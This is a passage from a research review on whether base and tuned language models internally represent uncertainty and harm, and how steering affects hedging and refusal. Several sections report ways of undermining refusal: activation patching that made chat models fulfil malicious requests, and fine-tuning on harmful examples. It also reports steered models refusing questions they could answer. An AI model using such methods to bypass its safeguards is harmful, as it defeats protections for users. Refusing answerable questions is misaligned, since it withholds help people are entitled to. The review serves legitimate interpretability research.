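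Evidence from both Gemma and Haiku indicates that familiarity affects whether a tuned model answers, but the signal with the larger effect differs between them. In Gemma 2 2B, adding the unknown-name signal had a large effect and adding the known-name signal had a slight one. In Haiku, the pattern was nearly reversed. This may reflect a difference between the models themselves, or it may come from the tools and steering strengths used.

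The circuit fits the argument from dormancy fairly well. Pretraining could supply the features for familiar and unfamiliar names, and post-training could connect the assistant's role to "can't answer". But every measurement here comes from the tuned Haiku. Without its base version, we can't tell which features post-training connected, which it strengthened and which it created.

### A latent that predicts errors

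Ferrando and colleagues report a second finding that is easily confused with the first. They looked for latents that predict whether a model is about to give a wrong answer, this time using only tuned models, mainly the tuned version of Gemma 2B, an older model than Gemma 2 2B. They excluded every question the model refused, and they dropped the players category entirely because the model refused almost all of its questions. They read the latents at a template token just before the answer and selected the one whose average activation differed most reliably between right and wrong answers.

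The best latent predicted errors with an AUROC of 73.2, where 50 is chance. So if we pick one wrong and one right answer at random, the latent is more active before the wrong one about 73% of the time, which makes it a useful but far from dependable warning.

In ordinary web text, the same latent is most active on passages about undisclosed or undetermined facts, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation or a game whose platforms have not been announced. The people in the story or the public lack this information, but a model may accurately represent the situation, for example that the police have not disclosed a man's condition. So the latent seems to represent the general idea of something being unknown, and the tuned model activates it more before its own mistakes. Pretraining could well have produced this idea, since pretraining text is full of such news reports. This experiment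 did not test whether a base model also activates the latent before its own errors.

### Telling the knowable from the unknowable

A base model can be uncertain about the next word for two reasons. After "Vänern is the largest lake in", there is one right continuation, and a model that spreads its probability over several countries lacks that fact. After "Vänern is", many continuations are reasonable, and even a perfect model would be uncertain. Researchers call the first kind epistemic uncertainty and the second aleatoric. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a probe on a base model's activations can tell them apart.

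Researchers used a larger model as a stand-in for the true distribution of English text, which is unknown. They selected tokens on which a small model's prediction had an entropy of 2 to 3 bits, which is about as uncertain as a choice among four to eight equally likely tokens. They labeled the uncertainty epistemic if the large model was nearly certain about the same token, and aleatoric if it was about as uncertain as the small one. They then trained a probe to distinguish the two using only the small model's activations. They balanced the two classes and matched them on the preceding token so that the probe could not rely on cues such as the fact that many different tokens can follow a period.

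The table gives AUROC on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is chance. The linear probes were trained only on Wikipedia articles. The threshold column shows the best result on Wikipedia from the small model's entropy alone.

| Small and large model | Entropy threshold | Probe, Wikipedia | Probe, code | Probe, European Parliament | Probe, Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B and 30B | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
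| LLaMA 7B and 65B | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Pythia 1.4B and 12B | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

A tougher baseline, made by retraining the small model's output layer on the large model's predictions, scored 0.63 to 0.75 on Wikipedia. The probes beat it in every case, though by much less with Pythia. They also transferred to code and parliamentary debates, so they probably didn't learn only patterns specific to Wikipedia. But the test left out the intermediate cases, and including them lowered the accuracy of the LLaMA 7B and 65B probe from about 85% to about 75%.

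Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that their method wrongly labels a fact as unknowable when the large model lacks it too. Also, because the small model is uncertain on every selected token, the probe needs to detect only whether the text calls for one specific item, such as a date, a surname or a technical term. A model could represent that a particular fact belongs here without representing that it lacks the fact. That signal and a spread-out prediction together amount to epistemic uncertainty, but an outside researcher combined them.

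The researchers also tested, without a probe, whether models act on the distinction. They showed the small model the passage completed with one of its own candidate tokens, then the original passage again. The model should copy this hint if it lacks a fact, but need not if the choice of token is open. On LLaMA 7B, the test predicted the large model's confidence with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71, but on three smaller Pythia models it did no better than chance. So although there is evidence from both families that the distinction is readable, only the LLaMA result is evidence that it affects behavior.

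### Neurons that turn confidence down

Some parts of a base model regulate confidence without regard to any particular fact. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies entropy neurons, which are units in the last MLP layer that have large output weights but almost no direct effect on any token's score.

Entropy neurons work through the model's last two steps. LayerNorm first divides the residual stream vector by a measure of its overall size. A matrix called the unembedding then converts the result into one score per token. Some directions in the vector, about a dozen of the 768 in GPT-2 Small, have almost no effect on these scores, and entropy neurons write almost exclusively along those directions. Their output therefore has almost no direct effect on the scores, but it makes the vector larger, so LayerNorm shrinks everything else.

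Suppose the part of the vector that determines the scores has length 3, and an entropy neuron adds a component of length 4 at right angles to it. The total length is now 5 instead of 3, so every score shrinks to 60% of what it was. If two tokens' scores differed by 2 points, they now differ by 1.2, and the leading token's probability falls from 88% to 77%, though it still leads. This has the same effect as raising the temperature, but the network does it internally and can adjust it at each token.

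Stolfo and colleagues tested this account in GPT-2 Small by fixing each neuron at its average activation and measuring how the loss changed, once normally and once with the LayerNorm divisor frozen. For 100 random neurons, freezing the divisor made no significant difference. For six entropy neurons, it removed much of the effect, and in some cases most. They found entropy neurons in five model families, including GPT-2 and Pythia, which had no assistant training. They also identified token frequency neurons, which lower confidence by moving the prediction toward each token's overall frequency in the corpus.

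The strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small slightly raises the loss when the model is right and prevents very large losses when it is confidently wrong. Its clearest use is on repeated text. In one experiment, the model processed the same 100 tokens twice in a row, which made the second pass easy to predict. Holding the neuron at its average level from the first pass reduced the entropy of the model's predictions on the second pass by up to 70%. Disabling the attention heads that detect repetition reduced the neuron's activity.

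Stolfo and colleagues call this hedging, though it changes the model's probabilities rather than its wording. If a model always writes its most likely token, rescaling the scores cannot change the next word, so it cannot make the model add "perhaps". In the repetition experiment, the neuron also responds when the model has good reason to be confident, so it guards against overconfidence.

### Is an unfamiliar name the same as an uncertain answer?

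Not recognizing a name and being uncertain about the answer usually go together in questions about obscure facts, but either can occur without the other. A model that has never encountered the basketball player Wilson Brown can be certain that he plays a ball game. A model trained on thousands of pages about Michael Jordan may be uncertain what he ate on a given morning. A hard multiplication can also leave a model uncertain, even though it involves no names.

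Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Asked the same about a less famous researcher, it declined. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active on the Karpathy question, apparently because the model recognized his name. When researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined that question too. Recognizing the name seems to have switched off the default refusal even though the model lacked the fact, so a familiarity signal can contribute to a hallucination as well as prevent one.

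Che and Li also separated familiarity from knowledge. They asked tuned Gemma 2 2B about the same entity under its common name and under a rare alias, and the model was more accurate with the common name. Copying the known-name latent's value from the common name to the alias did not recover that accuracy, so making a name register as familiar, at least through this latent, did not give the model access to the facts.

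Ferrando and colleagues write that this kind of knowledge awareness need not imply other forms of self-knowledge and may be specific to how models recall facts. Their design supports this caution. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the end of "12 Angry Men" cannot depend on whether the next words ask for the director or the running time. In completion prompts of this form, the latent has the same value for both questions, even if the model will get one right and the other wrong. It can indicate how much the model is likely to know about the film in general, but not whether it knows the particular fact requested. The error-predicting latent is read just before the answer, so it could reflect the whole question, but the evidence for it comes only from tuned models.

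## How steering produces hedged answers

A language model can give a different answer each time it is asked the same question, yet state every answer as plain fact. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, call the variation in meaning semantic uncertainty and the doubt in the wording verbal uncertainty. They define verbal uncertainty as one minus the probability a reader would assign to the claim after seeing only the answer. "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" is therefore more verbally uncertain than "Bournemouth", whatever the model's activations contain. Steering can change the wording fairly easily, but the argument from dormancy holds only if the new wording depends on uncertainty the model already had.

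### Hedges that match the model's own answers

A hedge is faithful if it appears where the model's own answers vary. To measure this, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, sampled 20 further answers to each question. The model's confidence in its original answer is one minus the share of samples that contradict it. A judge model then scored the answer's decisiveness, meaning how likely the claim sounds from the wording alone. For a response that contains one or more claims,

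faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|.

If a model answers "1961" without hedging but half of its sampled answers name another year, decisiveness is 1, confidence is 0.5 and faithfulness is 0.5. The score also drops when a model hedges more than its confidence warrants. The formula doesn't include correctness, so a model that names Sydney as Australia's capital nine times in ten is faithful if it sounds fairly sure.

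Yona and colleagues compared models by averaging faithfulness evenly over all levels of confidence. On this measure, a model that never hedges scores 0.5, because its faithfulness on each question equals its confidence. Five tuned models from Google and OpenAI scored between 0.52 and 0.57 with a plain prompt, and none hedged. When the prompt told them to hedge if uncertain, Gemini Ultra reached 0.70 on one set of questions, but most scores stayed below 0.6. Even in the best cases, decisiveness correlated only weakly with confidence. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) also found that most models' hedges are poorly calibrated by default and that better calibration requires explicit prompting or fine-tuning.

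Results from tuned models cannot show whether this gap existed before post-training. In *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations*, Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) compared base Llama 2 with the version its developers had trained on human feedback. They counted the hedge words in each response and tested how well the count separated wrong answers from right ones. They ran the same test on semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers vary in meaning.

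| AUROC (0.5 is chance) | Base Llama 2 | Tuned Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers on TriviaQA, from semantic entropy | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Wrong answers on TriviaQA, from hedge words | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Unanswerable questions, from semantic entropy | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Unanswerable questions, from hedge words | 0.69 | 0.75 |

On trivia, the base model had uncertainty that its wording barely reflected, as the argument from dormancy requires, but post-training did not make the wording reflect it. On unanswerable questions, such as which color of iPhone Einstein preferred, the base model's hedge words already carried some information, and post-training made them modestly more informative. Counting hedge words is a crude measure because it includes uses of "might" that have nothing to do with the answer.

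### What a useful hedge adds

In a hypothetical example, a model answers 100 questions without hedging, 60 correctly and 40 wrongly. Uniform steering makes it hedge nearly every answer, while selective steering makes it hedge mostly the wrong ones.

| | Right answers hedged | Wrong answers hedged | Hedged answers that are wrong | Unhedged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform steering | 54 of 60 | 38 of 40 | 38 of 92 (41%) | 2 of 8 (25%) |
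| Selective steering | 9 of 60 | 32 of 40 | 32 of 41 (78%) | 8 of 59 (14%) |

Overall, 40% of the answers are wrong. Under uniform steering, 41% of the hedged answers are wrong, so a hedge gives the reader almost no information about whether an answer is correct. Under selective steering, the error rate among hedged answers is nearly twice the overall rate, so only these hedges are informative in practice. Yet uniform steering hedges more of the wrong answers, 38 compared with 32, so a study that reported only this count would rank it higher.

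The example sorts answers by correctness because that is easy to count. A test of faithful hedging would sort them by how much the model's answers vary. In a semantically calibrated model, the two tests should mostly give similar results, since answers that vary more are wrong more often.

Real models without steering fall between these cases. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin et al., 2026) tested five open-weight models on 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version that omitted its subject, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" with no mention of Geronimo. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge. The AUROC was 0.56, compared with 0.525 for uniform steering and 0.825 for selective steering in the invented example. Among the questions that the models tried to answer, omitting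 the subject raised the error rate from 39.1% to 52.0%, but the share of wrong answers that contained hedges rose only from 22.3% to 27.3%, a difference that could be chance.

Making a model sound less sure about every answer cannot fix this. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows why, using the confidence that models stated when asked. Rescaling the stated values cut their calibration error from 0.16–0.27 to 0.005–0.032, but their AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was only 0.53 to 0.60. This kind of rescaling cannot raise the AUROC because it keeps the answers in the same order of confidence.

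### A direction for sounding uncertain

Ji and colleagues looked for a direction that controls verbal uncertainty in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, and also applied their final method to Llama 3.1 70B. All four models were instruction-tuned, although the paper mostly shortens their names.

The researchers gave the first three models questions from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and PopQA, with an instruction to hedge when uncertain. A judge model scored how decisive each answer sounded, and the researchers averaged the scores for each question over several answers. They then selected the questions with the most and the least doubtful answers and recorded the residual stream at each question's last token. At every layer, they computed the difference between the two groups' means, d, and scaled it to length 1.

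From the middle layers onward, the two groups formed separate clusters, and the directions from the three question sets were similar. Adding d at every token in these layers made the answers sound less certain, and subtracting it made them sound more certain. This held in all three models, and a direction from TriviaQA also worked on the other two question sets. Because a language model had both chosen the examples and graded the results, the researchers also extracted a direction without it, by comparing answers with a list of stock phrases of doubt, and this direction had the same effect in Llama.

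The direction seems to reflect declining to answer as much as hedging. The judge's instructions gave a decisiveness of 0 to any answer that avoided the question, whereas a sample answer containing "I'm not really sure" and "I think" got 0.6. For their main steering experiment, Ji and colleagues counted a question as doubtful only if its verbal uncertainty was at least 0.9, meaning a decisiveness of 0.1 or less. The model must have declined to answer most of these questions, so d mainly separates unhedged answers from knowledge refusals.

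The token position where they recorded the activations also matters. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compared sources of steering vectors in three instruction-tuned models and found that the strongest vectors came from points where a model was about to produce the target behavior. When a model has been told to hedge, the last token of the question is such a point. The direction could therefore represent the upcoming hedged reply and not the uncertainty that led to it.

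Verbal and semantic uncertainty were only loosely related, with an average correlation across questions of 0.34 in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.28 in Mistral, 0.32 in Qwen and 0.60 in the larger Llama. Part of the mismatch comes from how Ji and colleagues measured semantic uncertainty. They used the entropy of ten sampled answers, which is zero when all ten decline to answer, because the answers then share one meaning. All ten declined on 31% of PopQA's questions, many of which concern obscure people and things, but on only 1.4% of TriviaQA's. The correlation in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.05 on PopQA and 0.59 on TriviaQA. Still, many wrong answers were worded decisively even though the samples varied, and the researchers wanted to change these answers.

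Their method adjusts the push to the size of the mismatch:

α = semantic uncertainty − verbal uncertainty,

with both on a scale from 0 to 1, a minimum of zero and a maximum that depends on the model. A question with values of 0.8 and 0.1 gets a push of 0.7, and a question with values of 0.2 and 0.1 gets 0.1. They steered only those answers that a separate detector had flagged as probably wrong. The table gives percentages of all questions, averaged over the three sets. Before steering, practically every wrong answer was a confident one.

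| Tuned model | Confident wrong answers, before and after | All wrong answers, after | Refusals, before and after | Correct answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4 → 22.3 | 25.7 | 19.1 → 27.9 | 48.5 → 46.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9 → 29.1 | 35.4 | 7.8 → 21.2 | 45.3 → 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1 → 34.6 | 43.1 | 16.2 → 22.1 | 35.7 → 34.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7 → 23.5 | 27.0 | 6.1 → 10.1 | 64.1 → 62.9 |

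Confident errors fell by an average of about 30% relative to their starting rate, and correct answers fell slightly. But much of the drop in confident errors came from refusals. In Llama 3.1 8B, confident errors dropped by 10.1 points, and hedged errors accounted for only 3.4 of those points. In Mistral, they accounted for 6.3 of 17.8 points. In the other two models, they accounted for more than half of the drop.

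Steering added doubt mostly to wrong answers. On NQ-Open, the average verbal uncertainty of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.37 to 0.54 when the answer was wrong and from 0.17 to 0.24 when it was right. This was largely because the researchers sampled answers, measured how much they varied, and set the steering strength accordingly, so the direction only had to change the wording.

A variant of the method uses probes to estimate both kinds of uncertainty from the activations at the end of the question, instead of sampling repeatedly. In Llama 3.1 8B, confident errors on NQ-Open fell from 40.2% to 28.5% with the probes and to 26.2% with sampling. On PopQA, they fell from 33.7% to 29.7% with the probes and to 21.6% with sampling. The tuned model's activations therefore held some of the information needed to decide when to hedge, but the researchers still had to connect it to the wording themselves.

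Ji and colleagues also steered the same flagged answers in Llama 3.1 8B with random vectors in place of d. On TriviaQA, the random vectors lowered confident errors from 23.3% to 20.1%, about three quarters of the reduction from d. On the other two sets, they produced roughly 35% to 40% of d's reduction. They hardly changed the wording of the remaining errors, whose verbal uncertainty on NQ-Open went from 0.37 to 0.38. The direction therefore specifically affects how doubtful the model sounds, but some of the fall in confident errors may come from disturbing the model on questions it was likely to get wrong.

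Too strong a push can make the model withhold answers it would otherwise give. Asked which river bounds Manhattan besides the Hudson and the East, the model correctly named the Harlem River. With a moderate push, it wrote that it was not certain, then gave the same answer. With a push twice as strong, it wrote that it could not verify the river's name. In another case, the model's samples agreed on the horse that won the 2013 Grand National but differed on details such as the jockey, which inflated the semantic entropy. After steering, the model declined to name the horse because it lacked access to real-time data. A race run years earlier doesn't require real-time data, and the excuse sounds like a stock phrase from assistant training.

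Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in *U-Space*, using directions built from words of doubt and certainty rather than from model answers. Steering along these directions could make reasoning models hesitate and lose confidence even on simple questions. This is good evidence that the directions influence behavior, but it also means that hesitation under steering doesn't show that the model was uncertain before steering.

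### Certainty by default

In trivia experiments, researchers have to estimate how uncertain a model ought to be. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, used short stories that determine how uncertain the model should be. For example, a pencil is in the red, white or blue box, and it is not in the white one. A model asked whether the pencil is in the blue box should answer that it might be. If the story also rules out the red box, the model should answer that it is. The answer was uncertain in 300 stories and certain in 150.

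The researchers ran the post-trained version of Qwen3-4B in a chat format with its reasoning mode turned off. They tested three ways of expressing uncertainty: using a word such as "might", abstaining with "I don't know", and giving a confidence score from 1 to 5, where anything below 5 counted as uncertain. In stories where the answer was certain, the model consistently expressed certainty. In stories where it was uncertain, the model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases with words, 27% with abstention and 80% with scores. The 14% excludes 61 responses in which the model only listed the possible boxes or repeated the story.

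To find the mechanism, Mazzaccara and colleagues used transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but approximate the computation of an MLP layer using rarely active features. They looked in layers 20 to 29 for features that were more active in one kind of story than in the other and that pushed the next word in the matching direction, toward "might" and "could" or toward "is" and "did". They ranked the features on both measures and kept the top 20 for uncertainty and the top 20 for certainty.

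In stories that the model had answered correctly, weakening the 20 uncertainty features reduced the share of suitably uncertain answers from 99% to 69% at three quarters of the features' normal strength, to 39% at half strength, and to zero when the researchers turned them off. Turning off the 20 certainty features changed nothing, and the model still correctly answered every story that called for a certain answer. Weakening random features also had no effect.

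Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that certainty is the model's default and uncertainty overrides it. Many features are active both in stories that call for "is" and in stories that call for "might". Together they push the model toward "is", so removing 20 of them makes no difference. The model writes "might" only when a small extra group of features is strong enough to outweigh the rest, and otherwise it writes "is". The errors fit this account. In the stories that the model got wrong, only 43.5% of its uncertainty features were active, at about two thirds of their usual strength. Claude 3.5 Haiku has the opposite default, declining to answer unless it recognizes a name. But that default concerns missing facts about a person, and a model could easily have both.

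If weak uncertainty features cause the errors, strengthening them should correct the answers. Multiplying the 20 features by 1.5 corrected 23 of the 34 errors in answers given as words, and multiplying them by 2.5 or more corrected 32. Tripling the same features turned 30 of 82 wrong answers into "I don't know" and raised accuracy on abstention from 72.7% to 82.7%. Strengthening them also improved accuracy in Chinese and Italian, so they do more than promote particular English words. It had almost no effect on the confidence scores, correcting 1 of 241 errors, because the model had put 95% of its probability on the score 5 in these cases and the steering was too weak to change that.

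These corrections resemble dormancy more closely than Ji and colleagues' results do, because amplifying a weak signal was enough to change the answer. However, the researchers boosted the signal only in cases they already knew were errors. Accuracy could therefore only go up, and the experiment could not measure how often the same boost would have made the model write "might" when the pencil's location was certain.

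In a further test, Mazzaccara and colleagues boosted the features while the model answered questions about probable and improbable events, 70 of each. On improbable events, a stronger boost produced more doubt. On probable ones, some answers moved from somewhat certain to somewhat uncertain. For instance, "someone can start a fire" with kindling became "someone could". The very certain answers didn't change, and a stronger boost had no further effect. The boost therefore added some needless doubt, but its effect also depended on the question.

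### The missing test on base models

The closest experiment on base models concerns confidence stated as a percentage rather than hedged wording. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. In base Qwen2.5, a probe could estimate how often the model would get a question right in 50 attempts (correlation 0.80), even though the prompt never mentioned confidence. A second probe could predict the confidence the model stated when asked. The two probes used nearly perpendicular directions, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. The base model thus held usable information about its own accuracy, but largely along a different direction from its stated confidence.

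To steer stated confidence, Miao and Ungar put the same question to a model under prompts that called for different levels of confidence, then subtracted the activations for low stated values from those for high ones. Because only the prompt changes, the subtraction removes the question's topic and difficulty, along with most of the model's knowledge, or lack of it, about the answer. The result is a direction for stating a high or low number.

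Steering can substantially lower or raise the confidence a model states. On competition mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B stated an average confidence of 45.3% without steering, 18.2% when steered in one direction and 85.8% when steered equally strongly in the other. These figures appear to come from the base model, since the paper reports the tuned versions separately. The vector from base Llama also lowered the tuned version's average from 87.8% to 11.4%, or raised it to 95.8%, depending on the direction. This forward transfer suggests that post-training preserved at least part of the base model's mechanism for stating confidence.

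This evidence about numbers doesn't show that hedged wording works the same way. In Qwen3-4B, the features that reliably changed "is" to "might" barely changed the numeric scores. Miao and Ungar's steering also changes the stated number whether or not the model is likely to be right. To make the numbers match accuracy, they too had to estimate accuracy with a probe and adjust the steering to match.

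Training can evidently connect a model's internal uncertainty signal to the confidence it states. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes training Llama 3 8B to state calibrated confidence. The model's average stated confidence fell from 0.869 to 0.403, while its accuracy rose only from 0.345 to 0.358. The paper reports that this training mostly sharpened the late step from internal states to stated confidence and left the arrangement of those states intact. Training the model to write a special marker when it became uncertain during its reasoning changed the underlying computation more deeply. Whether training connects an existing signal or builds more of its own may therefore depend on how developers ask the model to express uncertainty. Both methods were designed for calibration, and ordinary safety tuning may not work like either.

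No published experiment appears to have steered the wording of answers in a base model, whether Pythia, OLMo, Gemma or Llama, and checked whether the new hedges fall on questions where the model's own answers vary, so this link in the argument from dormancy is untested for hedging. The test would not need a chat format, because a prompt with a few solved questions, some answered flatly and some with a "perhaps", would make both styles available to a base model. Researchers could then add the same steering vector on every question, without first measuring how uncertain the model was. If the hedges appeared mostly on the questions with varied answers, that would mean the model's own activations had determined which answers were hedged.

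## What risk-awareness means and where it has been found

The argument from dormancy starts from the premise that base models represent uncertainty and risk. Evidence about risk is harder to compare than evidence about uncertainty, because researchers use the word for at least three different things:

- Harm recognition is the ability to tell requests that could lead to harm from requests that could not.
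- Hazard recognition is the ability to tell whether a described situation is dangerous.
- Risk preference is a tendency to choose gambles or to avoid them.

A model can have any of these without the others. With only harm recognition, it could distinguish a request for a forged passport from a request for directions to the passport office, but it might miss the danger when a patient on the blood thinner warfarin mentions starting ibuprofen, a combination that can cause serious bleeding. A medical triage model with only hazard recognition could flag the patient's message but treat the forged passport request as ordinary text. A model with only a risk preference might always take a sure $5 over a 5% chance of $100. Both options are worth $5 on average (0.05 × $100 = $5), so the choice shows that the model prefers certainty, and it can make that choice without any information about crime or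 medicine.

Safety refusals depend mainly on harm recognition, and cautious advice depends on hazard recognition. Risk preference concerns what a model chooses, not what it detects, so it is weak evidence for either kind of recognition. All three differ from uncertainty, because a model can be quite certain that a request is harmful.

### Harmful requests in base models

*How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of harm recognition in base models. This is a different group from the Zhou and colleagues who named the superficial alignment hypothesis. Zhou, Yu and colleagues merged three public sets of malicious questions and had GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus generate normal questions for comparison. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each question, layer by layer, and trained two simple classifiers on it, one linear and one a small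 neural network with 100 units. They tested base and chat versions of models from five families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

The classifiers did little better than chance before the first layer, approached 80% accuracy after it, and exceeded 95% within a few more layers. Accuracy was about the same for base models as for chat models, so Zhou and colleagues conclude that models learn ethical concepts in pretraining.

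The poor result before the first layer doesn't rule out that classifiers at later layers rely on vocabulary, because at that stage the last token's vector contains only that token, and a classifier can't use the words in the rest of the question. The normal questions also came from two AI models and the malicious ones from elsewhere, so the sets may differ in style and topic as well as in harmfulness.

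*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared probes on model activations with a classifier that used only the words in each prompt. The probes separated harmful from benign prompts with an AUROC of 0.907 to 0.944 in three base models and 0.946 to 0.976 in their tuned versions, while the word-based classifier scored 0.834 to 0.846. Vocabulary therefore accounts for much of the separation but not all, and post-training improved the probes' performance only slightly.

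Zhou and colleagues also looked for what post-training adds, using the logit lens, which converts a vector from a middle layer into token scores as if it came from the last layer. In chat models, the middle layers gave high scores to words with a positive tone after normal questions and a negative tone after malicious ones. Later layers turned these into the opening of an answer or a refusal. In base Llama 2 7B, the middle layers gave high scores to the same neutral words, such as "answer", after both kinds of question.

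To check that the middle layers matter, the researchers replaced chat models' layer-23 vector at the end of a malicious question with one from a normal question. Llama 3 8B Instruct then fulfilled 24% of malicious requests, up from 0.2%. The rate rose from 11% to 79% for Vicuna 7B, but only from zero to 1.7% for Llama 2 7B Chat.

Both the base and tuned versions of a model distinguish the questions, but only the tuned version uses the difference in its response, which is roughly what we would expect from the argument from dormancy. However, some base models refuse harmful requests, so the prompt could be part of the reason the base version doesn't use the difference.

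### When moral distinctions appear in pretraining

Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at regular points during pretraining. Researchers can use them to estimate when a representation forms. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) probed 37 checkpoints of the base model OLMo 2 1B, covering its first 36,000 training steps, or about 76 billion tokens. The probes had to distinguish between paired sentences that were nearly identical.

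A probe could separate "She betrayed the woman" from "She greeted the woman" after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. By step 4,000, its accuracy on such pairs averaged about 95% across layers. Other pairs required the probe to combine several words to find the moral difference, as between lying to one's parents to protect a younger brother and lying to them to humiliate him. The probe could detect these differences at about step 5,000, after sentiment (step 2,000) and shortly before grammatical errors (step 6,000).

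The harder pairs still differ by a word or two, and a classifier that used only individual words reached 63% on them. Reblitz-Richardson therefore trained the probe on three types of sentence and tested it on a fourth that shared almost no contrasting words with them. The probe transferred to the fourth type, which is better evidence of a moral distinction than its early appearance is.

This study concerns descriptions of conduct, not requests. To recognize a harmful request, a model needs some representation of wrongdoing, but it also has to work out what someone could do with the answer. "How do I kill the lights?" is harmless despite its violent verb, and a harmful chemistry question may contain no alarming words. Probing the same checkpoints for harmful requests would show more directly when models begin to recognize them.

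What a base model learns about harm also depends on its corpus, which some projects alter deliberately. Like *Alignment Pretraining*, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) describes such a change. Its 1.7-billion-parameter models were pretrained on data that included safety-focused rewrites of harmful web pages, and it uses probes to measure how well their final layer separates safe from unsafe text. Such a model's ability to recognize harm would come from both pretraining and deliberate safety work.

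### Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse

In a tuned model, a probe that separates harmful from harmless requests may only be detecting that the model is about to refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate harmfulness from refusal in Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen2 7B Instruct. All three are tuned, and the study did not include their base versions.

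The researchers compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the chat template that follows it. When they left out the template tokens after the instruction, Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 96% to 59%, and the other two models also refused less. This suggested that the decision to refuse forms largely at those tokens.

They then examined the models' mistakes, which were harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. The activations on these requests mostly grouped by harmfulness at the end of the instruction, and by whether the model would refuse at the end of the template. The researchers used the difference in means at each position to compute a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction, which had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

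In a first steering test, they added each direction to harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction caused refusals for 94% of these requests at its best layer, and the refusal direction for 100% at its own best layer. In the other two models, the harmfulness direction was much less effective at causing refusals than the refusal direction.

Since both directions can cause refusals, this test can't show whether they represent different things. The second test appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no. A model that judges the request harmful should answer "Certainly", while one that is merely inclined to refuse should still say "No".

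| Direction added to a harmless request | Ordinary request | Request followed by the question about harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | Model answers it | "No" |
| Harmfulness | Model refuses, often in Llama 3 and less in the others | Shifts toward "Certainly" |
| Refusal | Model refuses | Mostly stays at "No" |

Zhao and colleagues also ran the test on harmful requests. Subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

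The result for the harmfulness direction is convincing. The same vector caused refusals in one setting and "Certainly" in the other, so it can't simply be promoting negative words. The claim that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgment of harm is less secure, because if that direction strongly promotes "No", this effect could hide a change in judgment.

A third test compared categories of harm in Qwen2. For requests involving hate, harassment or violence, subtracting the harmfulness direction derived from that category made the model answer "No" every time. Subtracting the adult-content direction had the same effect, but the political-campaigning direction produced a "No" only 32% of the time, and a direction averaged over all categories did so 52% of the time. The harmfulness directions were also less similar across categories than the refusal directions. The model therefore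 probably represents harm with several related directions, and a probe trained on one kind of harm may miss another.

The harmfulness signal also missed some of the harmful requests that the models had accepted, which is where a detector would have been most useful. When Zhao and colleagues tested it on such requests, it flagged 94% of them in Llama 2, 59% in Llama 3 and 55% in Qwen2. Nearly half of the accepted requests in Qwen2 therefore looked harmless by this internal measure too, so there was no harm signal to amplify.

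Fine-tuning on 50 to 400 harmful requests with compliant answers made a model accept new harmful requests but hardly changed its harmfulness signal on them. Training can evidently alter refusal while leaving harm recognition in place. Safety tuning might likewise add refusal without changing harm recognition, but this experiment began with a model that already had safety tuning, so it can't show where the signal came from.

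Other evidence suggests that post-training reorganizes more than the final decision. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) used pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero, to study how models produce harmful text. In tuned models, pruning could sharply reduce harmful responses with little damage to other abilities, but this was much harder in base models. The separation between harmful responses and other abilities emerged gradually across the training stages of OLMo 3 7B, and after pretraining and supervised fine-tuning it still depended largely on refusal. A base model may therefore recognize harmful requests without having the distinct mechanism for harmful responses that its tuned version has.

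### Hazards in 400 clinical cases

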